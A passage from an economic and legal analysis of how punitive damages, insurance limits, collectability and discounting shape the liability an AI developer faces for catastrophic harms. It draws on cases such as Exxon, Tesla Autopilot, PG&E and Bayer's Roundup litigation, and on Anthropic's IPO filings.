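Juries have also been erratic. The BMW jury awarded $4 million in punitive damages, but a second Alabama jury in a very similar case awarded comparable compensation and no punitive damages. *Exxon* cites a study of state civil trials in which the median punitive ratio for jury awards was 0.62:1, but the average was 2.90:1 because a few awards were enormous. When judges set punitive damages without a jury, the median was almost the same, at 0.66:1, but the average was lower, at 1.60:1.

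*Punitive Damages: How Judges and Juries Perform* (2004), by Viscusi and Joni Hersch, identified 63 punitive awards of at least $100 million. Juries made 95% of them, and the size of these jury awards was not significantly correlated with the compensation in the same case. Exxon had funded some of the related research on mock juries, to which Viscusi contributed, and the Supreme Court declined to rely on that research because of the funding. The 2004 study is less open to the same suspicion because it counts real verdicts.

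Some of the strongest opponents of the limits have been conservative judges. According to the Federalist Society, Justices Scalia and Thomas dissented in *State Farm* because they thought the Constitution's guarantee of due process does not limit the size of punitive awards. Justice Ginsburg, a liberal, objected that the Court was intruding on the states. Lawyers who represent victims worry more about deterrence. Plaintiff Magazine's *U.S. Supreme Court slashes punitive damages* argues that the *Exxon* ruling will make damage awards a weaker deterrent and that the reduced award was tiny for a company of Exxon's size.

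The complaint about Exxon's size is weaker than it looks, because whether a precaution is worth taking doesn't depend on what else the company owns or earns. The gap between the median and the average is a better argument against the limits. A company that cares about its expected payment should use the average, which is so high because of rare huge awards. Limits that remove only those awards can therefore remove much of the deterrence while leaving the typical case alone. The justices wanted penalties predictable enough that even a "bad man" could know the stakes in advance, but a developer that can predict a penalty may also decide that it can afford to pay.

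### State caps

Many states set stricter limits by statute. Virginia caps punitive damages at $350,000, a negligible sum for a frontier developer. Ohio limits most awards to twice the compensation, while Alaska's usual limit is three times the compensation or $500,000, whichever is greater. Nebraska bans punitive damages, and a few states, including Washington and Massachusetts, allow them only where a statute authorizes them. In 2008, the U.S. Supreme Court found that the states using a ratio had set limits ranging from one to five times the compensation.

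California, home to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, has no general cap on punitive damages. But courts often apply the law of the place where the injury happened, so one victim of a worm could recover several times its losses, while another victim of the same worm, in Nebraska, could recover only its losses.

### What happens to the largest awards

Judges have cut or cancelled most of the multi-billion-dollar punitive awards that made headlines.

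| Case and year of verdict | Compensation | Jury's punitive award | What was left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida smokers v. tobacco companies, 2000 | $12.7 million to three smokers | $145 billion | Nothing |
| Bullock v. Philip Morris, 2002 | $850,000 | $28 billion | $13.8 million, set by a second jury |
| *Exxon Valdez*, 1994 | $507.5 million | $5 billion | $507.5 million |
| Anderson v. General Motors, 1999 | $108 million | $4.8 billion | $1.09 billion, then an undisclosed settlement |
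| Ingham v. Johnson & Johnson, 2018 | $550 million, later $500 million | $4.14 billion | $1.62 billion |
| Pennzoil v. Texaco, 1985 | $7.5 billion | $3 billion | $1 billion, then a $3 billion settlement of the whole case |

This is a selection of famous cases, so it may exaggerate how harshly judges treat large awards. Viscusi and Alison Del Rossi assembled a fuller list of 100 punitive awards of at least $100 million and found that punitive ratios in such cases fell after *State Farm*. The decision thus seems to have affected what juries and trial judges award, as well as what survives an appeal.

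Two of the cases are especially relevant to AI. In Ingham, 22 women blamed Johnson & Johnson's talcum powder for their ovarian cancer. A Missouri appeals court let them keep punitive damages of more than three times their compensation, and the US Supreme Court declined to intervene, so 1:1 is not a firm limit even when compensation reaches hundreds of millions of dollars. In the second case, Texaco had bought an oil company that Pennzoil had already agreed to buy. Texaco is the only defendant in the table that owed billions in compensation, and its final ratio of punitive damages to compensation was about 0.13:1.

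### The Tesla Autopilot verdict

The most relevant recent case involves Tesla's Autopilot, driver-assistance software that partly controls a car. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

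In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami put 33% of the blame for a fatal crash on Tesla (Bloomberg Law, *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2025). Tesla owed about $43 million of the $129 million in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages, which the jury imposed on Tesla alone. The company had refused to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025). The plaintiffs had argued that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to the roads it was designed for and done more to keep drivers attentive. The jury also heard suggestions that Tesla had deleted data about the crash, according to Marquette University Law School.

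Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) listed the case as pending that summer.

Much of the dispute over the amount is about which compensation figure to compare with the punitive damages. Bloom compared the $200 million with the full $129 million, which gives a ratio of about 1.6:1. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants the appeals court to use only Tesla's share, which gives 4.7:1 and exceeds Florida's cap of 3:1. The Chamber argues that a company 1% to blame for a $1 million injury could otherwise face $3 million in punitive damages on a $10,000 share. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia make a similar request, according to Electrek's *Florida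 AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, argues that the Constitution allows no more than 1:1.

| Possible result of the appeal | Punitive damages | Tesla's total |
|---|---|---|
| The court upholds the award | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| It applies Florida's 3:1 cap to Tesla's share | $127.7 million | $170.3 million |
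| It allows only 1:1 on Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $85.1 million |
| It upholds compensation but not punishment | $0 | $42.6 million |
| It rules for Tesla on everything | $0 | $0 |

The same question could change an AI developer's punitive damages by billions of dollars. In the $50 billion cyberattack imagined earlier, $27 billion of the losses were traceable, and the developer's 30% share of those was $8.1 billion. A 1:1 limit would allow up to $8.1 billion in punitive damages if the judge used the developer's share, or up to $27 billion if the judge used the whole traceable loss.

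The case also provides some evidence that juries will punish a company for how it designs and markets automated systems, even when they think a careless user deserves most of the blame. But it involved a physical product and a death, and a jury might be less angry about lost business income.

### A range for $10 billion in compensation

Suppose a developer owes $10 billion in compensation after any reduction for shared fault, and a jury finds that it was reckless. In a state without a cap, a 1:1 limit would allow $10 billion in punitive damages and a 9:1 limit would allow $90 billion. The total would be between $20 billion and $100 billion.

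The lower end is much more likely. The Supreme Court suggested a 1:1 ratio when compensatory damages are substantial, and $10 billion is substantial by any standard. The ratio upheld against Johnson & Johnson would give about $32 billion, while the one against Texaco would give only $1.3 billion. Deaths and injuries would push the figure up, because physical harm counts as more serious than financial loss under the first guidepost. Even the bottom of the range would be a record, since no American company has paid punitive damages close to $10 billion.

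These figures also assume that the jury finds recklessness, which a developer would not take for granted. If the developer expects that finding in one of every five cases it loses (an assumed rate), punitive damages add an average of $2 billion at a 1:1 ratio and $18 billion at 9:1. It should then enter $12 billion to $28 billion for L, before allowing for what claimants could collect. The full range of $20 billion to $100 billion is the right one for testing whether even severe punishment, if imposed, could outweigh the value of staying ahead.

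## Working out how much could be collected

A court judgment gives a claimant the right to collect money, but the developer may not have enough to pay. For the richest developers, this becomes a serious problem only once damages reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Beyond that point, a company has no financial reason to prevent further losses, because it could never pay for them.

### The judgment-proof problem

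In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of someone who has $30,000 and causes an accident that makes them liable for $100,000. They can lose only $30,000, so the other $70,000 has no effect on how careful they are.

In Shavell's model, a firm spends x on care, and an accident causing a loss of ℓ happens with probability p(x), which falls as x rises. The efficient level of care minimises x + p(x)ℓ. But a firm that cares only about its expected profit, and whose assets, y, are smaller than the loss, will minimise x + p(x)y. It spends too little on care, or nothing if its assets are small enough. It may also take up activities that it should avoid altogether. Shavell imagines an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage.

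For an AI developer, the collectable sum, K, replaces y. A developer that could pay at most $200 billion has the same financial reason to prevent a $200 billion disaster as a $2 trillion one. It also gains nothing financially from a safeguard that would shrink the larger disaster to $500 billion, because it would pay $200 billion either way.

Shavell found that the extra incentive from negligence eases the problem, but only if K is large enough. Suppose a developer has a K of $200 billion and could spend $3 billion on a precaution that cuts the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 2% to 1%. The precaution would save the developer an expected $2 billion under strict liability, but $4 billion under negligence if courts accept it as reasonable care. With a K of only $100 billion, the expected saving under negligence would fall to $2 billion, and the developer would skip the precaution under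 either rule.

### Where the money could come from

Claimants could draw on five layers of money:

1. The developer's insurance.
2. Its cash and investments.
3. Its future earnings, if it pays over several years.
4. Money it raises by selling new shares.
5. The company itself, which a bankruptcy court can sell or hand over to the people it owes.

An estimator should not simply add these up, because they overlap. A company's market value is what investors will pay for its cash and future earnings, after subtracting its debts. Selling new shares or handing the company over in bankruptcy raises money by giving up part of those same earnings.

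The shareholders' own wealth is normally out of reach, because limited liability means they can lose only what they invested. Amazon and Google own parts of Anthropic, for example, but someone harmed by an Anthropic model could not collect from them just because they are shareholders. Courts sometimes make an exception, called piercing the corporate veil, mostly when the owners have abused a company's separate legal status. Shavell lists this exception among the possible remedies for the judgment-proof problem, since owners whose own wealth is at risk may make the company more careful.

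### Insurance

In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had secured cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. According to Bipasha Dey of Reuters, another person told the newspaper that the real figure was much lower, but everyone agreed that the cover fell far short of what OpenAI might need for the multibillion-dollar lawsuits it faced. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) reported that OpenAI had raised $60 billion from investors by then, so even $300 million was only 0.5% of the amount raised.

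OpenAI had also considered self-insurance, which means setting aside its own money for claims. A developer can do this through a captive, an insurance company that it owns. A captive may keep some money safe for claimants, but it adds to K only if it buys cover from outside insurers.

Cover is low partly because insurers do not want to sell more. Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber risk at the insurance broker Aon, told the *Financial Times* that the industry does not have enough capacity to cover companies that build models. Developers may not want to buy very large policies either. If a developer with a K of $200 billion bought $1 trillion of cover, about four-fifths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. Shavell showed that a firm in this position will buy no cover if it cares only about its expected profit.

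Anthropic warned investors about the shortage of insurance in the prospectus it published in October 2026, before first selling shares to the public. It said its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). It also gave a stronger warning, that a catastrophic incident would be more than any single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). Insurers may also lack the expertise, according to *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026).

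The warning alone is weak evidence, because companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves if shareholders later sue. But the size of the insurance industry supports the warning. American property and casualty insurers hold roughly $1 trillion of capital to back all their policies, including those for cars, houses and hurricanes. Hurricane Katrina, the costliest disaster insurers have ever faced, cost them about $100 billion in today's money.

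#### Exclusions and new policies

Businesses that use AI are losing cover too. In January 2026 the insurance data company Verisk introduced standard clauses that let American insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. By August insurers seemed to be preparing wider AI exclusions, according to *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026). Three months later, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) described exclusions spreading through both general and professional liability policies, and told brokers that most of their clients had not checked.

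Other policies do not mention AI. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports that this omission could lead to disputed claims. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, also expects disputes over the new exclusions. A hospital whose insurer refuses to pay for an AI system's mistake has more reason to sue the developer, so these changes could increase the claims on K without adding money to it.

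New insurers are filling a little of the gap. In 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began selling a policy, developed by the start-up Armilla, for companies that face claims over errors by chatbots and other AI tools. Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, plans to monitor its customers' AI agents, block bad decisions and insure the remaining risk. It has raised $10 million, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Companies of this size may help a firm whose chatbot misquotes a price, but they cannot pay for much of the damage from a national disaster.

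Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, worries that the lack of cover will discourage businesses from using AI. The lack of cover could also make developers either more or less careful. Shavell found that insurance preserves a firm's incentive to be careful if the insurer can observe the firm's precautions and charge less for better ones, but weakens that incentive if the insurer cannot. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, reached the same conclusion about compulsory insurance.

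#### Punitive damages

Whether a developer can insure against punitive damages depends on the state. California and New York do not allow it, because damages paid by an insurer do little to punish the wrongdoer. Virginia expressly allows it for deaths and injuries, even when the conduct was wilful and wanton, as long as the harm was not intentional. Some large companies buy special policies in Bermuda to avoid the bans. Since many leading developers are based in California, it is safest to assume that the developer would pay punitive damages itself.

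#### The insurance limit does not cap the developer's loss

A developer can lose more than its insurance covers. If it has $300 million of insurance and owes $5 billion, the insurer pays the first $300 million and the company pays the other $4.7 billion. The policy limit comes close to capping what claimants can collect only when the company has little money of its own.

Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). Scarce insurance makes lawsuits more threatening to a rich developer, because more of each payment comes from its own funds.

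### Cash and commitments

Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised when it published its prospectus, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Williams (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* that Google and Berkshire Hathaway were the only companies other than banks with larger cash reserves at the end of June 2026.

The share sale in November raised another $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic was selling 97% of the shares listed in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and existing shareholders were selling the rest. If that proportion held in the final sale, Anthropic received about $79 billion before fees, which would bring its cash to roughly $210 billion. That is more than twice the $100 billion at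 the top of the range for a reckless developer that owes $10 billion in compensation.

However, Anthropic has promised to spend far more than it has. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) breaks down the total, most of which is for computing power:

| Part of the $895.4 billion | Amount |
|---|---|
| Due in the year after September 2026 | $69.8 billion |
| Due by the end of 2030, including the first year | $447.5 billion |
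| Subject to conditions or termination rights | $213.8 billion |
| Minimum payments to Google | $121.3 billion |
| Minimum payments to Amazon | $110 billion |

The rows overlap, so they do not add up to the total. Anthropic expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under contracts without a fixed price. These are mostly bills for services it has not yet received, and it plans to pay them largely from future revenue. Williams warns that it could struggle to pay them if its growth slows.

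If a disaster drove customers away and Anthropic still had to pay its suppliers, the next year's bills alone would use up a third of its cash, probably before any court had ruled on a claim. K therefore depends on what the developer has left when damages are due, so today's balance sheet is only a starting point for estimating it.

### Market value is not cash

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 each, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). That valuation is the share price multiplied by the total number of shares. Investors bought only about a twentieth of the company at $83 a share, and nobody has offered to pay $1.5 trillion for all of it.

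A company's share price also reflects the profits investors expect. After a disaster, customers might cancel, regulators might order the company to withdraw its best model, and engineers might leave for a rival. BP's share price fell by about half in the ten weeks after the Deepwater Horizon explosion, although the company could still pay its bills.

A developer can still raise a lot of money after such a fall. If its business were worth $500 billion after a disaster, before counting $100 billion owed to victims, it could raise the $100 billion to pay them by selling new shares amounting to 20% of the company. The old shareholders would be left with the other 80%, worth $400 billion. Limited liability protects their houses and savings, but the payment still comes out of the value of their shares.

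A developer could also pay in instalments out of its profits, as the tobacco companies have done. This works best for a company with large, dependable profits. Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but it made an operating loss.

### How PG&E paid wildfire victims

In November 2018 a worn hook broke on a transmission line owned by the California utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E). The break started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise. PG&E already faced claims over fires in 2017. Its shares fell from about $48 to under $18 within about a week, and it filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, expecting to owe more than $30 billion.

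The company left bankruptcy in July 2020 under a plan that promised fire claimants $25.5 billion:

| Claimants | Amount promised | Form of payment |
|---|---|---|
| A trust for people who lost relatives, homes or businesses | $13.5 billion | Half cash, half PG&E shares |
| Insurers that had paid for fire damage, and investors who had bought those claims | $11 billion | Cash |
| Local governments and other public bodies | $1 billion | Cash |

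The trust received about 22% of PG&E. The stake was supposed to be worth $6.75 billion, but it was worth less than $5 billion when PG&E left bankruptcy. The share price later recovered, but the approved claims were still larger than the fund, and the trust eventually paid victims about 70% of what it had decided they were owed.

Paying in shares left the victims partly dependent on the success of the company that had burned down their homes. If an AI developer paid the people it harmed in shares, their compensation could likewise depend partly on whether it won the race.

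The case also shows why K can be much larger than a company's market value after a disaster. At their lowest in January 2019, PG&E's shares were worth about $4 billion in total, yet fire claimants received several times that. The share price was low because investors had already subtracted the payments they expected PG&E to make. An estimate of K should start with the value of the damaged business before subtracting the award, so that the award isn't subtracted twice.

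Most of PG&E's customers could not switch to another electricity network, so the utility kept its revenue throughout its bankruptcy. This was an advantage for its victims. An AI developer's victims would lack it because the developer's customers can move to a rival's model in days.

### Sharing with other creditors

In an American bankruptcy, lenders with a claim on particular property, such as a data centre, are paid first from the value of that property. Legal fees, some wages and some taxes come next. Most other creditors, including suppliers and injured people, then share what remains in proportion to what the company owes them. Shareholders come last.

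Anthropic's computing suppliers would thus compete with its victims, but probably not for the full $895.4 billion. A bankrupt company can cancel contracts for future services. The supplier can claim for its loss, but it normally has to subtract what it can earn by selling the same capacity to others. Federal law also limits what a landlord can claim for the rest of a long lease. If Anthropic fails while computing power is still scarce, its suppliers may lose relatively little.

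Suppose a disaster destroys a developer's business and leaves only $210 billion in cash, with no secured lenders. Victims are owed $300 billion. If suppliers claim $100 billion, the victims get three-quarters of the cash, or about $158 billion, and if suppliers claim $300 billion, they get half, or $105 billion. Customers may have claims too, because Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities, according to Sellers, which are promises to cover someone else's legal losses without limit.

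Punitive damages are the hardest to collect. When a court liquidates a company, it pays punitive damages only after ordinary creditors have received everything they are owed, so a 9:1 punitive award against a developer that cannot cover its victims' losses would be worth nothing. The award could still matter in a reorganisation like PG&E's, where the company survives and its creditors negotiate over how to divide its value.

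### How many deaths would exhaust the company

The simplest way to find the ceiling on liability is to divide the developer's value by the payment for each death. At an assumed $10 million per death, payments for about 150,000 deaths would use up the full value of a company worth $1.5 trillion. This is a generous payment, made up of the earlier figure of $2 million in compensation plus punitive damages of four times as much.

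The table repeats the calculation for $2 million and for $14.2 million, which the Department of Transportation uses as the value of a statistical life. It also includes cases where a disaster reduces the company's value to an assumed $500 billion or leaves it with only its cash. The table assumes that claimants get all the money and that insurance adds nothing.

| Payment per death | Full market value ($1.5 trillion) | Damaged business ($500 billion) | Cash only ($210 billion) |
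|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 750,000 deaths | 250,000 deaths | 105,000 deaths |
| $10 million | 150,000 deaths | 50,000 deaths | 21,000 deaths |
| $14.2 million | 106,000 deaths | 35,000 deaths | 15,000 deaths |

The first column is the least realistic, since a company that had just killed 150,000 people would not keep its full market value. Some disasters would exceed every figure in the table. Covid-19 officially killed about seven million people, so an engineered epidemic that killed as many would create $70 trillion of liability at $10 million per death, nearly 50 times Anthropic's market value.

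For smaller disasters, the most that could be collected depends heavily on which developer is responsible. Anthropic probably has enough cash to pay the whole $21.6 billion from the worst version of the $50 billion cyberattack. A start-up with $5 billion could pay less than a quarter of it.

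## Discounting for delay and for the chance of never paying

A developer with enough cash to pay an award in full may still count it as much less than the full amount, because the payment would come years later and might never come. For example, a 50% chance of having to pay $100 billion in eight years has a present value of about $20 billion at a discount rate of 12% a year, or about $37 billion at 4%.

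These assumed figures go into the P × L × d part of the earlier test. P is 0.5 and L is $100 billion. The discount factor, d, is 1 ÷ (1 + r)⁸, where r is the yearly discount rate. At 12%, d is 0.40, and at 4% it is 0.73.

### The chance of payment

P is easier to estimate in steps. Someone has to trace the harm to the developer, and the victims have to sue and then win or settle. Judges may then cut the award, or the victims may accept less to avoid an appeal. The table multiplies assumed figures for these steps for two kinds of harm.

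| Step | One large, visible disaster | Thousands of small frauds |
|---|---|---|
| Someone traces the harm to the developer | 90% | 5% |
| The victims sue | 100% | 20% |
| They win or settle | 80% | 50% |
| Share of the award that the developer finally pays | 70% | 70% |
| **P** | **50%** | **0.35%** |

Each percentage assumes that the steps above it have already happened. The share of the award is an average rather than a probability, so L must stay at the amount the jury awards to avoid counting the same reduction twice.

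The 70% is close to the figure in *Posttrial Adjustments to Jury Awards* (Shanley and Peterson, 1987), which found that defendants paid an average of 71% of jury awards. The largest awards generally shrank the most. In Texas malpractice suits from 1988 to 2003, 98% of plaintiffs with awards above $2.5 million received less than the full sum, and the average cut was 56%. Doctors' insurance limits probably explain much of that cut, so an estimator who has already capped the award at K should not subtract that part again.

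Punitive damages are especially vulnerable to being overturned. According to IADC, an association of defence lawyers, a California judge threw out a $950 million punitive award against Johnson & Johnson for lack of clear and convincing evidence of malice.

Victims' chances at trial are hard to predict even when many have similar claims. By January 2026, juries had heard ten trials over PCBs (a group of banned industrial chemicals) in a Washington State school. Bayer (2026), whose subsidiary Monsanto made the chemicals, reports that 49 of the 80 plaintiffs won damages.

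A claimant can also win at trial and on a first appeal and still lose. John Durnell, who blamed Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup for his cancer, sued in 2019 and won $1.25 million. A state appeals court upheld the award, News From The States reports, but in June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled against him. The ruling undercut thousands of similar claims, so the outcomes of separate lawsuits over one product can depend on a single legal question. An AI developer might hope for a ruling or a new statute with the same effect, and a long delay allows more time for either.

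### How long payment takes

The delay runs from the day a developer skips a precaution to the day it pays damages. The harm may come years after the model's release, and the time from harm to payment depends largely on how hard the defendant fights the claim.

| Event | What happened next | Time since the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse of an apartment building in Surfside, Florida, 2021 | A judge approved a settlement of about $1 billion in 2022 | 1 year |
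| Camp Fire, 2018 | PG&E funded the victims' trust in 2020 | Under 2 years |
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | BP had paid over $6 billion by mid-2012, and the court-supervised programme closed in 2021 | 2 to 11 years |
| Tesla Autopilot crash, 2019 | The jury reached its verdict in 2025, and Tesla's appeal was pending in mid-2026 | Over 7 years |

These are well-known cases rather than a random sample, but eight years looks reasonable for a developer that contests everything and too long for one that wants to settle. The delay can be much longer. The victims of the *Exxon Valdez* spill waited almost twenty years for punitive damages.

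Appeals can account for much of the delay. In the first of the PCB trials, a jury awarded three teachers $185 million in 2021. An appeals court threw out the verdict in 2024, the state's highest court restored it in October 2025, and Monsanto settled two months later.

### Which discount rate fits

The assumed 4% rate is roughly what a safe government bond might pay, and the assumed 12% rate is a return investors might demand from a risky technology company. A company normally uses the higher rate to value its own projects, so its managers may be tempted to use it for lawsuits too.

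Discounting at the lower rate usually gives a better measure of what the debt costs shareholders. To be sure of having $100 billion in eight years, a developer would need to put about $73 billion into bonds at 4%. It could instead invest $40 billion in its own business and hope to earn 12% a year, but if the business did badly, it would still owe the full $100 billion. The extra return compensates the developer for that risk and does not make the debt smaller.

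Uncertainty about the verdict does not justify the higher rate either. P already includes the chance of winning in court, and the verdict has little to do with whether the stock market rises or falls. Investors can spread that sort of risk by owning shares in many companies, so they have little reason to demand extra return for bearing it.

A higher rate can make sense for a start-up that has excellent uses for its money and cannot raise more on fair terms. It also makes sense when the award would take the whole company, because the claimants would then receive whatever the company was worth at the time, a sum as risky as its shares. In that case, 12% is the right rate if the estimator starts from the company's expected value in eight years. The company's value today needs no discount, because today's share price already reflects the wait.

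$37 billion is therefore the better estimate of the cost to shareholders when a developer can afford the award. The $20 billion figure helps predict what managers will do if they apply one discount rate to everything.

### Interest on judgments

A defendant that delays payment after losing usually owes interest. Federal courts use the yield on one-year US Treasury securities, compounded annually. California's usual rate is 10% a year without compounding. This interest starts at the judgment, so it does not cover the years before trial. Some states allow interest for those years, but often not on losses such as pain, which have no definite value until the jury sets one.

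Suppose the judgment comes in year five and the developer pays in year eight, after its appeals fail. The table shows today's value of the threatened damages, still assuming a 50% chance of payment.

| Interest during the three years of appeals | Discounted at 12% | Discounted at 4% |
|---|---|---|
| None | $20 billion | $37 billion |
| 4%, compounded (assumed federal rate) | $23 billion | $41 billion |
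| 10%, not compounded (California) | $26 billion | $47 billion |

California's interest rate can make delay more expensive for a developer. If the developer is sure to lose and discounts at 4%, paying $100 billion in year five costs $82 billion in today's money, while paying $130 billion in year eight costs $95 billion. At a 12% discount rate, waiting would save the developer about $4 billion.

### Developers in a hurry

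Managers may care less about a distant payment than their shareholders do. An executive who expects to leave in three years can take credit for an early release and leave the lawsuit to a successor. This concern applies less to a company whose founders plan to stay. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's founders will largely run the company indefinitely through a special class of share.

A developer might also expect AI to transform the world before any court could rule, making a later judgment irrelevant because money no longer mattered, governments and courts had changed completely, or nobody was alive to collect. If each year brings a fixed chance that the payment stops mattering, the expected cost of a $100 billion judgment falls quickly as the delay grows. The chances below are assumed.

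| Yearly chance that the payment stops mattering | Discounted at 12% | Discounted at 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $20 billion | $37 billion |
| 10% | $9 billion | $16 billion |
| 20% | $3 billion | $6 billion |

Some developers plan around very rapid change. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones, and that the company will lose to its rivals without it.

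But a developer that ignores a judgment due in eight years because money will not matter should also ignore the profits it expects to earn by then. Anthropic seems to expect money to matter, since about half of its $895.4 billion in spending commitments falls due after 2030. The argument for ignoring the judgment is stronger for a developer that mainly wants the power to shape what happens during the transformation, because it could get what it wants from winning before the judgment is due.

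Investors may make managers feel some of the pressure they otherwise would not. If shareholders learn that a company has taken on an expected liability worth $37 billion today, they should immediately value the company at $37 billion less. An executive paid in shares then loses money years before the court rules, even if they plan to leave before the ruling.

### Bayer and Roundup

Bayer, the German maker of drugs and farm chemicals, bought Monsanto for $63 billion in June 2018. Thousands of Roundup users with non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a blood cancer, were already suing Monsanto over the weedkiller. The World Health Organization's cancer agency had classified glyphosate, Roundup's active ingredient, as "probably carcinogenic" in 2015. Bayer denies that Roundup causes cancer, and the US Environmental Protection Agency considers glyphosate unlikely to do so when used as directed.

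In August 2018 a California jury awarded $289 million to Dewayne Johnson, a school groundskeeper. Bayer's shares fell by about a tenth on the next trading day, reducing its market value by roughly €9 billion, more than thirty times the award. The drop was so large because investors had also raised their estimates of what the other claims against the company would cost. An appeals court cut Johnson's award to $20.5 million two years later.

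This supports the argument that investors react long before a company pays, but it also shows that they can be slow to respond to public information. The lawsuits and the cancer agency's finding were public when Bayer completed the purchase, yet its shares fell sharply only after a verdict. Investors later sued Bayer in Germany and the United States, saying it had told them too little about the risk.

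Investors in an AI developer may have the same problem. Nolan reports that Anthropic's prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but shareholders cannot learn from a general warning which release skipped a month of testing. Even if they find out, they can sell their shares but cannot easily replace founders who control the company.

#### Why Bayer lost so much value

Bayer's market value fell from about €90 billion in the summer of 2018 to about €20 billion in late 2024. Lieb (2026), in *Court approves $7.25 billion settlement with Bayer over claims Roundup weed killer*, reports that Bayer had set aside $16 billion for Roundup cases before adding a settlement of up to $7.25 billion. The total of about $23 billion, or €20 billion, directly explains less than a third of the fall. Investors may have feared larger payments in 2024, so the lawsuits' full effect on the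 share price could have been greater.

Bayer had other troubles. Fortune (2024) reported that it lost €4.18 billion in the third quarter of 2024 and cut its earnings forecast after a large drop in sales of glyphosate weedkillers. It had also borrowed heavily to buy Monsanto, and its best-selling drug was losing patent protection.

Single-day share price changes help separate these causes only when there is one piece of important news. In November 2023 a Missouri jury awarded $1.56 billion against Monsanto on a Friday, and over the weekend Bayer stopped a major trial of a new blood thinner. Bayer's shares fell 18% on Monday, a drop that can't be attributed entirely to either event.

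Good business news can also hide growing legal costs. Bayer added more than €900 million to its legal provisions in the third quarter of 2025, but its shares rose 4.5% on better-than-expected earnings, according to FOX 41 Yakima's *Bayer beats forecasts but weedkiller woes still weigh*. EconoTimes' *Bayer Raises 2026 Adjusted EBITDA Outlook as Drug Sales Rise* (2026) reports that drug sales were still helping Bayer a year later, when it raised its 2026 forecast despite another quarterly loss.

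#### The 2026 settlement

Bayer proposed the $7.25 billion settlement in February 2026, after the US Supreme Court had agreed to hear the Durnell case but before it ruled. Its shares rose 7.4% that day and then fell as investors considered the obstacles, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bayer’s $7 Billion Bid to End Roundup Curse Draws Skepticism* (2026).

In June the Court ruled 7–2 for Monsanto. Hjelmaas, in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*, explains that federal pesticide law bars claims over a missing cancer warning if the Environmental Protection Agency approved the label without one. In October a Missouri jury rejected a claim based on other grounds, including defective design. A Missouri judge approved the settlement on November 20, but opponents could still appeal.

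By then people had made about 200,000 claims, but juries had heard only about two dozen cases. Average payments under the settlement range from $10,000 to $165,000, depending on the claimant's age, illness and exposure to Roundup, whereas a Georgia jury had awarded $2.1 billion in a single case. Multiplying the number of claims by the most famous verdicts would give an estimate thousands of times too high.

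The payments can last up to 21 years, but Bayer expects to pay most of its legal costs much sooner. In a call with investors, Bayer (2026) forecast legal payments of about €5 billion in 2026 and roughly €1 billion in each of the next five years, after which they would drop significantly.

Bayer's experience also supports the worry about managers. None of the six people on its management board at the end of 2025 had been on the board when Bayer agreed to buy Monsanto in 2016. Bill Anderson, the chief executive who negotiated the settlement, joined in 2023. His predecessor, Werner Baumann, led the purchase and stayed for another four years after shareholders cast about 55% of votes against endorsing management's conduct at the 2019 annual meeting.

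### When the loss reaches the accounts

A company often has to record a legal loss before the final judgment. Under the international rules that Bayer follows, it books a provision when a past event has more likely than not left it owing money and it can estimate the amount reliably. American rules also require a probable loss and a reasonable estimate, but accountants usually take "probable" to mean well above 50%. If an American company can estimate only a range and no figure in it is a better estimate than the others, it books the lowest. It generally has to disclose a significant loss that is reasonably possible but not probable.

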